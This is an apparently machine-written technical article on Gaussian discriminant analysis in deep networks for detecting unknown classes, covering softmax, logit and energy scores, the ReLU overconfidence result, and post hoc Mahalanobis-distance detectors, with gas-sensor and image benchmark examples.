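# Gaussian discriminant analysis in deep networks: class-conditional Gaussians and spherical boundaries for detecting unknown classes

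## Known classes, unknown classes and Gaussian discriminant analysis

Gaussian discriminant analysis (GDA) is a statistical classification method. It models each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with a centre and a spread, and uses Bayes' rule to work out which class most probably produced a new observation. Researchers apply it inside deep neural networks chiefly to detect inputs from unknown classes. A network trained in the usual way to sort inputs into a fixed list of classes gives every input one of those labels, even an input that belongs to none of them. If each class fills its own Gaussian region, a system can reject an input that falls far from every region.

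### A sixth gas

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Gas Sensor Array Drift Dataset* (2012) contains 13,910 measurements of six gases: ammonia, acetaldehyde, acetone, ethylene, ethanol and toluene. Sixteen chemical sensors at the University of California San Diego took the measurements over 36 months, at gas concentrations from 5 to 1,000 parts per million. Eight numbers summarise each sensor's response, so each measurement has 128 numbers.

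Lee, Yu and Yu (2020), in *Multi-Class Data Description for Out-of-distribution Detection*, trained a small network on five of these gases and tested it on all six. They ran the experiment six times, leaving a different gas out of training each time. Each test set combined held-out measurements of the five training gases with every measurement of the sixth. In all six runs, an ordinary classifier labelled at least 99.65% of the held-out measurements correctly, but it mislabelled every measurement of the sixth gas because it could only choose among the five it was trained on.

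One remedy is to distrust the network's chosen label when the network assigns it a low probability. How well this worked depended heavily on which gas was missing from training. In the worst run, the network classified 99.71% of the familiar measurements correctly, but its probabilities separated familiar gases from the new one no better than chance.

The five gases in the training data are the known classes, and the sixth is an unknown class. The network's layers compute a series of intermediate vectors between the 128 input numbers and the label. The last of these before the final classification step is the latent vector, written $z = f(x)$ for an input $x$, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. GDA in deep networks uses latent vectors instead of the raw sensor readings, which are fixed, because training can move the latent vectors until each class sits in a compact region.

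### Open-set recognition and out-of-distribution detection

Two lines of research address this problem under different names. Open-set recognition asks for a classifier that labels inputs from the known classes correctly and flags inputs from classes absent from its training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection asks whether an input comes from the same distribution as the training data (in-distribution, or ID) or from another one. For a classifier with several classes, the two tasks are nearly the same. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists three differences. The first, which is mostly habit, is that open-set researchers split one dataset by class and train on part of it, while OOD researchers train on one whole dataset and use others as the unknown data. For instance, the known data might be photographs of ten kinds of object and the unknown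 data pictures of house numbers. Second, open-set work discourages extra training data because its theoretical guarantees don't allow for it, whereas some OOD methods train on collected outliers. Third, OOD detection covers more kinds of task, such as classifying inputs that carry several labels at once. By these conventions the gas experiment is an open-set test, although Lee, Yu and Yu call it OOD detection.

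A distribution can also change without any new class appearing. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a classifier of cats and dogs. A dog in a raincoat against a dark background is a case of covariate shift, because the input looks different but the right label is still "dog". A fox is a case of semantic shift, because no available label is right. Both kinds of shift can occur in the gas data. The sensors' responses drifted over the 36 months, so a late measurement of ethanol differs from an early one but should still be labelled "ethanol". Toluene should be rejected if the training data had none. A detector that rejects whatever looks unusual will reject both. Most OOD work, and all open-set recognition, aims to detect semantic shift.

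The measured difficulty of detecting unknown classes depends on the benchmark. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, ran methods from each line of research on the other's tests and found that methods that did well on one set tended to do well on the other. With the network's highest class probability as the score, average AUROC (a measure of separation for which 50% is guessing) was 93.4% against six foreign datasets and 88.9% on four open-set splits. The known classes differ between the two sets of tests, so this is not a clean comparison, but the gap fits the intuition that a class from the same collection, photographed in the same way, is harder to spot than pictures from elsewhere. Detecting unknowns may be harder still in practice. *A Benchmark Protocol and Fairness Analysis Towards Open-Set EEG Seizure Type Classification*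 (2026) points out that the unknowns in brain recordings are rare or physiologically ambiguous seizures, which have little in common with the held-out image classes of the usual benchmarks.

### Scores, thresholds and measures

A detector of unknown classes reduces each input to one number, the confidence score $S(x)$, and compares it with a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat y(x)=\begin{cases}\text{the most probable known class} & \text{if } S(x)\ge\tau\\ \text{"unknown"} & \text{if } S(x)<\tau\end{cases}$$

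*Open Horizons* (2025) uses the same rule with the sign reversed, so a large score means "unknown". Both conventions are common. An engineer can choose $\tau$ without data from unknown classes by setting it so that a fixed share of held-out known inputs, often 95%, is accepted as known.

Most papers treat known inputs as the positive class. The true positive rate (TPR) is then the share of known inputs that the detector accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of unknown inputs that it accepts. The true negative rate (TNR), the share of unknown inputs that it rejects, is one minus the FPR. Lowering the threshold raises both TPR and FPR, so a value for one means little without a stated value for the other.

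| Measure | Meaning | Value for pure guessing |
|---|---|---|
| FPR95 | share of unknown inputs accepted when 95% of known inputs pass | 95% |
| TNR at 95% TPR | share of unknown inputs rejected at the same threshold | 5% |
| TNR at 85% TPR | share of unknown inputs rejected when 85% of known inputs pass | 15% |
| AUROC | chance that a random known input scores higher than a random unknown one | 50% |
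| AUPR | area under the curve of precision against recall | share of the positive class in the test set |

Lee, Yu and Yu use the 85% standard, which is easier than the 95% standard. A detector allowed to reject 15% of known inputs catches at least as many unknown inputs as the same detector allowed to reject only 5%, so readers cannot directly compare results from papers that use different standards.

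AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold varies. AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, also covers all thresholds, but it depends on the make-up of the test set. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are positive, and recall is another name for TPR. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, which set standard tests for the field, report AUPR with each class as the positive one for a network trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and tested against pictures of scenes. Guessing would give an AUPR of 33% with the known images as positives and 67% with the unknown ones as positives; their detector reached 89% and 97%. Its AUROC was 95% either way, because swapping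 the classes does not change that measure. The choice of positive class matters in practice, since *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-image benchmarks, treats unknown inputs as positive but still sets the threshold for FPR95 where 95% of the known ones pass.

In the worst gas run, the ordinary classifier had an AUROC of 49.5%, which is no better than guessing, but its TNR at 85% TPR was 35%, which is well above chance. Both can hold only if, at some stricter thresholds, the detector accepted a larger share of the sixth gas than of the five known ones. A good AUROC can also hide poor performance at a particular threshold. *TriScore* (October 2026) reported open-set results for a range of detectors that work on an already trained network. On a split of CIFAR-10 into known and unknown classes, the highest class probability gave a respectable AUROC of 85.5%, but at the threshold that accepts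 95% of known images, it also accepted 70% of unknown ones (its FPR95). On handwritten digits, it accepted 12%. Averaged over four such splits, the three detectors that the paper's discussion singles out for their FPR95 accepted between 48% and 50% of unknown images.

### The steps of Gaussian discriminant analysis

A discriminative classifier directly computes the probability of each class given the input, whereas a generative classifier first models the distribution of the data in each class and then derives those probabilities from it. GDA is generative, and in a deep network it models $d$-dimensional latent vectors $z$.

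It starts from a prior $\pi_k$ for each class $k$, the probability of that class before anyone has looked at the input. It then assumes that the latent vectors of class $k$ follow a Gaussian with mean $\mu_k$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$. The mean is the class centre. The covariance matrix records how far the class spreads in each direction and how the coordinates vary together. The class-conditional density, which states how probable a latent vector is given the class, is

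$$p(z\mid k)=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^{d/2}\,|\Sigma_k|^{1/2}}\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12 D_k^2(z)\Big),\qquad D_k^2(z)=(z-\mu_k)^\top\Sigma_k^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

$D_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance, the distance from the class mean in units of the class's own spread. Bayes' rule turns prior and density into the posterior, the probability of the class given the vector:

$$P(k\mid z)=\frac{\pi_k\,p(z\mid k)}{\sum_j \pi_j\,p(z\mid j)}.$$

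The denominator is the density of all known data at the point $z$. Its only role here is to make the posteriors add up to one.

The parameters come from the training data by maximum likelihood, that is, by taking the values under which the observed data are most probable. For $N$ training examples, $N_k$ of them in class $k$, the estimates are the obvious ones:

$$\hat\pi_k=\frac{N_k}{N},\qquad \hat\mu_k=\frac1{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}z_i,\qquad \hat\Sigma_k=\frac1{N_k}\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\hat\mu_k)(z_i-\hat\mu_k)^\top.$$

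The main modelling decision is how much freedom to give the covariance. If every class has its own full covariance, each class is an ellipsoid with its own shape and orientation. The boundary on which two classes are equally probable is then a quadratic surface, so the method is called quadratic discriminant analysis. This is the most flexible choice, but it also has the most parameters to estimate. With 128 latent dimensions and five classes, there are 41,280 separate covariance entries. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) notes that if a class has fewer examples than the latent space has dimensions, the estimated matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined.

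A tied covariance avoids most of this. All classes share one matrix $\Sigma$, the average of the class covariance matrices weighted by class size. In the same example, that leaves 8,256 entries, each estimated from the examples of all five classes. This assumes that every class has the same shape. The boundaries become flat and the method becomes linear discriminant analysis, as described in *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis*, a documentation page for the Python library scikit-learn.

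The isotropic case is simpler still because each class has a single variance $\sigma_k^2$ for all directions. Its covariance is $\Sigma_k=\sigma_k^2 I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, and its contours are spheres. Lee, Yu and Yu's method, Deep-MCDD, makes this assumption and trains the network to satisfy it. Isotropic covariances may or may not be tied across classes. The boundary between two classes is a sphere if their variances differ and a plane if they are equal.

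When the covariances differ, comparing classes by density requires the full log-density, not just the Mahalanobis distance, because the factor $|\Sigma_k|^{-1/2}$ differs between classes. For example, suppose that in one dimension a narrow class has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a wide class has mean 20 and standard deviation 10. The point 2 has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4 from the narrow class and 3.24 from the wide one, so the wide class is nearer by this measure. But the narrow class is about seven times as dense at that point, because the wide class spreads the same total probability over ten times the length.

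### From a tied covariance to softmax

The final step of an ordinary classifier is the softmax function. The network computes a linear score $w_k^\top z+b_k$ for each class, with a weight vector $w_k$ and a bias $b_k$, takes the exponential of each score and divides by their sum. GDA with a tied covariance leads to exactly this formula. To see it, expand the squared distance:

$$D_k^2(z)=z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z-2\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}z+\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k.$$

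The first term is the only quadratic one, and it contains no $k$. The factor $\exp(-\tfrac12 z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z)$ therefore appears in the numerator of Bayes' rule and in every term of the denominator, and it cancels, along with the constant in front of the Gaussian. What remains is

$$P(k\mid z)=\frac{\exp(w_k^\top z+b_k)}{\sum_j\exp(w_j^\top z+b_j)},\qquad w_k=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k,\qquad b_k=-\tfrac12\mu_k^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k+\log\pi_k.$$

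Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used this equivalence to motivate a score based on the Mahalanobis distance for networks that already have a softmax. They suggested that the latent vectors of such a network might be Gaussian. Gaussians with a tied covariance imply a softmax posterior, but the converse is false. Suppose that every class density has the form $h(z)\exp(w_k^\top z+c_k)$, where $h$ is any positive function for which these densities exist and $c_k$ is a constant that makes the total probability one. The factor $h(z)$ cancels just as the quadratic term did, and the posterior is again a softmax of linear functions. The Gaussian is one choice of $h$ among infinitely many, so we have to measure real latent vectors to find out whether they are close to Gaussian.

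For the detection of unknown classes, the cancelled term is the one that matters. The ratio of two posteriors makes the loss plain:

$$\log\frac{P(k\mid z)}{P(j\mid z)}=\tfrac12\big(D_j^2(z)-D_k^2(z)\big)+\log\frac{\pi_k}{\pi_j}.$$

The squared distances affect the posteriors only through their differences, so adding a million to the squared distance from every class leaves all the posteriors unchanged.

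A two-dimensional example shows how far this can go. Let two classes have means $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, the identity matrix as their common covariance, and equal priors. A new latent vector lies at $(3,20)$. Its squared distance is 436 from the first mean and 400 from the second. Half the difference is 18, so the posterior for the second class is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-18}}\approx 0.99999998.$$

The vector $(3,0)$, the centre of the second class, has squared distances of 36 and 0 from the two class centres. Half the difference is again 18, so the posterior is exactly the same. The weight vectors are $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$. Since their second coordinates are both zero, changing the second coordinate of a latent vector by any amount doesn't affect the softmax output.

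The density falls sharply along the same path. In two dimensions, 95% of a class with this covariance lies within a squared distance of 6 from its mean. At a squared distance of 400, the density is $e^{-200}$ times its value at the mean, or roughly $10^{-87}$. A training set of any realistic size would almost certainly contain no member of the class that far out.

The posterior can even rank inputs in the wrong order. The point $(0,0)$, halfway between the means, has a squared distance of 9 from each. Its density under each class is about 1% of the peak, so it is an unusual but conceivable member of either. Its highest posterior is 0.5, so a system that used the highest posterior as its confidence score would give this point a much lower score than $(3,20)$ and reject it first.

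The posterior gives the probability of each known class, assuming that the vector belongs to one of them. The class-conditional density measures how typical the vector is of a given class, and if it is tiny for every known class, that assumption is doubtful. A generative classifier computes both, so its user can take the label from the posterior and the confidence score from the density.

The density of the known data does not give the probability that an input is unknown. Calculating that probability with Bayes' rule also requires the density $p_u(z)$ of unknown inputs and their frequency, and by definition there is no training data for estimating either. If unknown latent vectors were spread evenly over the space, $p_u$ would be constant, and a threshold on the density of the known data would be the best rule available. However, an even spread is not guaranteed. For example, a network trained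 without toluene may map it close to the centre for ethanol, where the density is high, and the threshold will then accept it as known.

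## Why softmax probability does not mark the edge of a class

Reusing a trained classifier takes the least work of any way to reject unknown inputs. Its softmax probabilities do not measure how far an input is from the known classes, as the two-class example showed, so researchers have tried several ways to get a better confidence score from the same network.

### From probabilities to logits

Write $\ell_k=w_k^\top z+b_k$ for the linear score of class $k$, usually called its logit. The baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel is the maximum softmax probability:

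$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\frac{e^{\ell_k}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}.$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability as a score because, in their experiments, correctly classified examples tended to have a higher maximum than misclassified or unknown ones. They also noted that a network seldom spreads its probability evenly, even for an unknown input, because softmax is a smooth version of a function that puts 1 on the largest logit and 0 on the rest.

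*Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) introduced ODIN, which adds two steps. ODIN nudges the input slightly in the direction that raises its top probability, which helps if known inputs gain more from the nudge than unknown ones. It also divides every logit by a temperature $T$ before applying softmax. For $K$ classes and a large $T$, the score is approximately

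$$\frac1K\Big(1+\frac{\ell_{\max}-\bar\ell}{T}\Big),$$

where $\ell_{\max}$ is the largest logit and $\bar\ell$ the average one. At $T=1$, the probability is already close to 1 once the top logit leads its rivals by five or six, and any further lead barely registers. At a high temperature, the ranking of inputs depends on the top logit's lead over the average, with no such ceiling.

In its main result, ODIN cut the share of unknown images accepted at a 95% true positive rate from 34.7% to 4.3%. Lee, Yu and Yu objected that studies of this kind tuned their settings on part of each test set, including unknown inputs, which nobody has before deployment.

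No temperature can recover what all the logits have in common. The logits $(12,2,2)$ and $(5,-5,-5)$ give identical probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences. Two later scores skip the normalisation. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, proposed the largest logit itself, and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) proposed the negative of a quantity called the free energy:

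$$S_{\text{ML}}(x)=\max_k \ell_k,\qquad S_{\text{E}}(x)=T\log\sum_k e^{\ell_k/T}.$$

At $T=1$, the energy score is the logarithm of the softmax denominator, as *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out. It exceeds the largest logit by at most $\log K$, or 2.3 for ten classes, so the two scores usually behave alike. They are also tied to the softmax score by

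$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}=S_{\text{ML}}-S_{\text{E}}.$$

The softmax score is a small difference between two numbers that may both be large. In an example from *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, a known image and a picture of a house number had softmax scores of 1.0 and 0.99, but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11.

An engineer can apply the energy score to an existing network without changing it. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation on images of plant disease, also describes a fine-tuned version, which needs examples of unknown data because training penalises the network when known inputs score too low or unknown ones too high.

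It is a little surprising that the common level of the logits carries any information. Ordinary training minimises the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so it does not directly control that level. Any difference in the level between known and unknown inputs is a by-product of training.

### Regions with no outer edge

A softmax classifier chooses class $k$ wherever

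$$(w_k-w_j)^\top z+b_k-b_j>0\quad\text{for every } j\ne k.$$

Each inequality holds on one side of a flat boundary, and the region of class $k$ is the intersection of these half-spaces. Together, the regions fill the latent space. A class can have a bounded region if other classes surround it, but this requires many classes in few dimensions. With at least $K-1$ dimensions and no exact alignment among the weight vectors, every region is unbounded, as in the gas classifier, which has five classes and 128 latent dimensions.

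Each class then has a direction in which its logit grows faster than all the others. As a latent vector moves in that direction, it keeps its label and its top probability tends to 1. Any probability threshold below 1 therefore leaves the acceptance region unbounded in that direction.

Raw logits do not mark the edge of a class either. In the two-class example with means $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, the logits are $-3z_1-4.5$ and $3z_1-4.5$, apart from a shared constant. The largest logit is 4.5 both at the centre of the second class and at $(3,20)$. At $(30,0)$, which is 27 standard deviations from the nearest mean, it is 85.5. The maximum-logit and energy scores undo the softmax normalisation, but the logits lack the squared-distance term that Gaussian discriminant analysis would supply, so both scores are far higher at $(30,0)$ than at the class centre.

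A real network might never produce such latent vectors. However, *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output $\max(0,t)$ for an input $t$, almost always give high-confidence predictions on sufficiently distant inputs. The argument has three steps.

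1. Each unit either passes its value on or outputs zero. For a fixed pattern of active units the whole network is linear apart from a constant, so its logits are $Vx+a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. There are finitely many patterns, and they divide the input space into finitely many convex regions.
2. Multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$. The resulting ray cannot leave a convex region and come back, so beyond some value of $\alpha$ it stays in one region for good.
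3. In that last region, the lead of class $k$ over class $j$ is $\alpha(v_k-v_j)^\top x+a_k-a_j$, where $v_k$ is row $k$ of $V$. The class with the steepest slope eventually leads all others by an unlimited margin, and its probability tends to 1.

Suppose the two leading logits on the final stretch are $0.2\alpha+1$ and $0.1\alpha+3$. They are equal at $\alpha=20$. At $\alpha=100$ the gap is 8, and the class with the steeper logit has a probability of 99.97%.

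The theorem fails where two slopes tie exactly, which happens for almost no direction unless two rows of $V$ are identical. Hein and colleagues call identical rows hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. Temperature scaling divides the gap between logits by a constant, so confidence still approaches 1, but farther from the data. Softmax alone does not cause this high confidence. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bumps $e^{-\gamma\|x-x_i\|^2}$ centred on the training examples $x_i$. Far from the data, all the bumps vanish and the softmax probabilities approach $1/K$.

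Hein and colleagues also ran the construction on networks trained on four image datasets, scaling up random noise until the top probability reached 99.9%. The median scaling factor ranged from 1.5 for handwritten digits to 28.1 for house numbers. Pixel values have a fixed range and the theorem needs an unbounded one, so most of the scaled images were invalid. But when the researchers projected them back into the valid range, at least 98.7% still had a top probability above 95% in every ordinarily trained network. Training against worst-case noise cut that share to between 0% and 50%, though scaling could still produce high confidence. Standardised sensor readings have no fixed range, so the theorem applies directly to a ReLU network that classifies gases from them.

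### Small latent vectors and the overlap argument

Lee, Yu and Yu motivate Deep-MCDD with the seemingly opposite observation that unknown inputs tend to get low probabilities for all known classes. They reason that the latent vectors of these inputs must therefore lie near the origin, and infer that known and unknown inputs may overlap heavily in the latent space of a softmax classifier.

Vaze and colleagues found evidence for the short vectors when they trained a network on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and tracked the average length of its latent vectors. All images had vectors of similar length early in training, but the vectors of known classes later grew much longer than those of unknown ones. They argue that a longer vector widens the gaps between logits, which lowers the loss when the network classifies an example correctly but risks a large penalty when it is unsure. On this account,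 training keeps the vectors of uncertain examples short, and unknown images resemble those examples. They also found that vector length alone was a good confidence score.

Softmax hides much of this information about length because the top probability is already close to 1. Vaze and colleagues overstate this slightly when they say that softmax cancels the information. Their classifier had no biases, so doubling a latent vector doubles every gap between logits and still raises the top probability.

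The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. The theorem applies far along a ray, where input values are extreme. An ordinary photograph of an unknown object has the same range of pixel values as the training data and activates the network weakly. Both effects appear in the tests by Hein and colleagues. Their CIFAR-10 network had an average top probability of 95% on known images, 80% on house numbers and 74% to 76% on three other collections of photographs. The same network reached 99.9% on noise once they had scaled it up enough.

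Low softmax probabilities don't by themselves show that an unknown input overlaps with the known classes in feature space. They don't even imply that its feature vector is short, because a long vector also has equal logits if it is perpendicular to all the differences between weight vectors and the biases are equal. A short vector doesn't imply overlap either. If several classes in two dimensions are each centred 10 units from the origin with a standard deviation of 1, an unknown input at the origin is 10 standard deviations from every centre, and a detector based on distance would reject it easily. The unknown input overlaps with the known classes only if some known inputs also have vectors near the origin. This can happen under softmax training, because a class can stretch inwards along its own wedge-shaped region and still be classified correctly.

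Lee, Yu and Yu plot the gas data with ammonia left out of training, and the overlap is clear. However, they reduced the latent space to two dimensions for the plot, which leaves very little room for five classes. In the two-dimensional network of Vaze and colleagues, uncertainty could appear only as a shorter vector. With the full 128 dimensions, the softmax score had an AUROC of either 85.5% or 95.9% when ammonia was the unknown gas. The matching row is uncertain because the results number the gases from 0, while the text calls ammonia class 3. At either value, most ammonia measurements were separable from the known gases.

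Short vectors can't explain some of the other failures in the same experiments. On DriveDiagnosis, a dataset with 48 attributes and 11 classes, the softmax score had an AUROC below 50% in six of the 11 runs, and 4.4% in the worst. In that run, the unknown inputs nearly always had higher top probabilities than the known ones. Near the origin the logits are close to their biases, so probabilities there should be moderate unless the biases differ greatly. Growth along a ray would fit these results better, but nobody has tested that explanation on this dataset.

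### Why good classifiers often detect unknown classes

Ordinary classifiers still detect unknown classes better than we would expect from this geometry. On the standard small image benchmarks, Vaze and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between a network's accuracy on known classes and its AUROC for detecting unknown ones. Across networks of many designs that classify the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the correlation was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for dissimilar ones. Within one family of networks, it was at least 0.99 for both.

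They used the finding to build a stronger baseline, combining longer training, heavier image augmentation and other standard techniques with the maximum-logit score. This raised the average AUROC on six benchmarks by 15.6 percentage points over the published softmax baseline, slightly ahead of the best specialised methods. According to the paper's figures, about 14 of those points came from better training and less than 2 from replacing the softmax probability with the logit. The published baseline had been weak partly because its networks had trained for only 30 passes through the data.

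Vaze and colleagues base their theoretical justification on calibration, the match between a classifier's predicted probabilities and how often it is right. They reason that a better classifier should be better calibrated, so its low probabilities should be a more reliable sign that something is wrong. But calibration covers only inputs from the known classes, so a perfectly calibrated classifier can still give any probability to an input from an unknown class.

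A more concrete explanation, the familiarity hypothesis, is that these scores work mainly by detecting the absence of familiar features. A logit is a weighted sum of the coordinates of $z$, and many of those coordinates respond to patterns that helped separate the training classes. An unknown object contains fewer such patterns, so it activates fewer coordinates with positive weights, and even its largest logit is low. This would explain both the short vectors and the benefit of better training, which produces more specific features.

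The same account predicts that a detector may reject a known object that is half hidden, because some familiar features are missing. The detector may also accept a picture of a dog beside an unknown animal, because all the dog's features are present. *Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (2023) describes another case, in which an input is unusual because of a feature that the network never learned to represent. Methods that rely only on familiar features consistently miss this kind of novelty. Fitting a Gaussian to the latent vectors does not help, because the vectors do not contain the missing feature.

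Activation strength also varies for reasons unrelated to novelty. *GHOST*, an open-set method that models each class's features as a Gaussian, rescales the logits to reduce the effect of feature magnitude. It starts from the observation that rejection quality can differ greatly between known classes, which an average AUROC does not show.

### Unknowns close to a known class

If the scores measure familiarity, the hardest unknowns to detect should be those that share most of their features with a known class. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for cases where the classifier confidently mistakes a new category for a similar known one. Even the strong baseline of Vaze and colleagues had an AUROC of only 72.8% on ImageNet classes similar to the known ones.

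Chen, Xiao and Fang (2026), in *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns*, tested detectors on unknown images to which a classifier gave a top probability of at least 90%. On photographs of bird species, a softmax threshold accepted 44% of these images as known, compared with 16% of all unknown images. On aircraft models, it accepted 87% of the high-confidence images, compared with 31% of all unknown images.

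Better features did not remove the problem. When DINOv2 replaced an older, weaker image encoder, the share of known aircraft correctly classified and accepted rose from 10% to 50%, but the share of high-confidence unknowns accepted also rose, from 48% to 87%. This is consistent with the link between accuracy and AUROC, because AUROC averages over all unknown images and all thresholds. The two encoders may also have rejected different shares of known images, so part of the rise in accepted unknowns could come from the choice of threshold.

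As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose EGUR-A, which checks whether there is enough evidence to accept the input as a member of the predicted class specifically. It measures the distance to that class's nearest training examples, compares this with the distance to other classes, checks the labels of the surrounding examples, and compares the distances to the class centres. It uses the weakest of these results, so a good result on one check cannot make up for a bad one on another. EGUR-A combines this with a measure of how far the latent vector lies outside the subspace that known data mostly occupy. To make the comparison fair, every detector in the table is set to reject the same share of known images.

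| Images | Known images rejected | Softmax | Maximum logit | Energy | EGUR-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 41% | 26.1% | 33.1% | 33.3% | 19.8% |
| Aircraft | 70% | 32.6% | 47.2% | 46.6% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet, similar classes | 24% | 84.7% | 44.7% | 44.1% | 33.6% |

*Share of high-confidence unknown images accepted as known; lower is better.*

The logit and energy scores beat the softmax probability on ImageNet but lose to it on birds and aircraft. Keeping the magnitude of the logits does not reliably help here, which makes sense if these unknowns activate the familiar features strongly. EGUR-A does better throughout, but its aircraft result requires rejecting 70% of known aircraft, which few applications could accept. An existing score based on the same kind of subspace measure came close to EGUR-A on aircraft, with 9.7%, and accepted slightly fewer unknown images overall.

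Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot separate unknowns that fully overlap a known class in the latent space. *Known Meets Unknown* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limit for methods based on distances to cluster centres or class prototypes, so the problem isn't specific to softmax. *SmoothOperator* (Bahavan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) takes the success of well-trained classifiers as evidence that the arrangement of the latent space matters most. It describes a shift towards training that makes known classes compact and well separated. Its own adjustment to such training raised AUROC by up to 4.7% on benchmarks where unknown classes resemble the known ones.

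## Fitting Gaussians after training: the Mahalanobis distance

An ordinary softmax classifier turns every input into a latent vector, so anyone with the training data can fit a Gaussian to each class after training and use the fitted densities to reject unknown inputs. Methods that leave the trained network unchanged in this way are called post hoc. Lee and colleagues introduced the Gaussian version in 2018, and later detectors, including Deep-MCDD, are still compared against it.

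### The score and its two additions

One pass over the training data gives the latent vectors, and the maximum-likelihood formulas then give the class means $\hat\mu_k$ and the tied covariance $\hat\Sigma$. The confidence score of an input with latent vector $z$ is minus its squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$S_{\text{M}}(x)=-\min_k\,(z-\hat\mu_k)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_k).$$

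Because all classes share one covariance, the nearest class also has the highest density, and the score needs no correction for class volume. In the two-class example, the point $(3,20)$ scores −400 and the class centre $(3,0)$ scores 0, so a threshold easily separates them even though softmax gives both the same output.

Lee and colleagues added two refinements. Before scoring an input, they change it slightly in the direction that raises its score:

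$$\hat x=x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x S_{\text{M}}(x)\big).$$

The gradient shows whether brightening a given pixel would raise or lower the score. The formula uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$. ODIN makes the same kind of change using the softmax probability.

The other refinement uses several layers of the network. At the end of each block of layers, Lee and colleagues average every feature map (a grid of responses to one learned pattern) to a single number. They fit class means and a tied covariance to the resulting vectors and compute a distance for that layer. The final score is a weighted sum of these distances, with weights from a logistic regression trained to separate known from unknown examples.

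They measured the effect of each addition on a ResNet, a common image network, trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against SVHN, a collection of house number photos.

| Score | AUROC | TNR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 89.88% | 32.47% |
| ODIN | 96.65% | 86.55% |
| Mahalanobis distance, last layer only | 93.92% | 54.51% |
| with input pre-processing | 98.30% | 92.26% |
| with several layers | 98.37% | 91.45% |
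| with both | 99.14% | 96.42% |

The plain distance beats the softmax probability but falls well short of ODIN, which has its own pre-processing step. Most of the final result therefore comes from the additions to the plain distance. House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 images in texture and colour as well as in class, and early layers respond to such differences, so these layers might help less with an unknown class photographed in the same way as the known ones.

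For these results, Lee and colleagues chose the settings for both additions using 1,000 known images and 1,000 images from the same unknown dataset as the test. They also tried replacing the unknown images with adversarial examples, which are known images altered slightly to fool the classifier. The TNR against house numbers then fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, as the known data, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%. ODIN fell further under the same restriction, to 40.3% and 12.2%, so the Mahalanobis distance still did better, but its best-known figures depend on having examples of the unknowns.

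Adding a class to the fitted Gaussians also takes little computation. Once a chemist has labelled some measurements of the sixth gas, an engineer can compute their mean, update the tied covariance and treat the gas as a sixth known class. Lee and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-100 by training on half the classes and adding the rest. On a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, classifying by the distance scored 40.0%, compared with 32.7% for retraining only the softmax layer.

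### Whether softmax training makes classes Gaussian

A softmax posterior is compatible with Gaussian classes but does not require them. A small change to the two-class example shows how badly a Gaussian can fit classes of another shape. The first coordinate is still Gaussian with variance 1 around −3 or 3. In both classes, the second coordinate is now near 10 half the time and near −10 the other half, with variance 1 around each value. The second coordinate carries no information about the class, so the posterior is the same function of $z$ as before and the same softmax weights remain optimal. The cross-entropy loss is also unchanged, so training does not favor the Gaussian arrangement over this one.

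The fitted means are still $(-3,0)$ and $(3,0)$, but the fitted variance of the second coordinate is now 101. A typical member of the second class, at $(3,10)$, has a squared distance of about 0.99 from its mean. An unknown input at $(3,0)$ lies in a gap with almost no training data, yet its squared distance is 0, the best possible score.

Lee and colleagues gave two experimental results to support the Gaussian assumption. Assigning each test image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using softmax, and a two-dimensional plot of the latent vectors showed ten separate clusters. Neither result tests the shape of the clusters. In the example with the gap, choosing the nearest mean is also as accurate as softmax.

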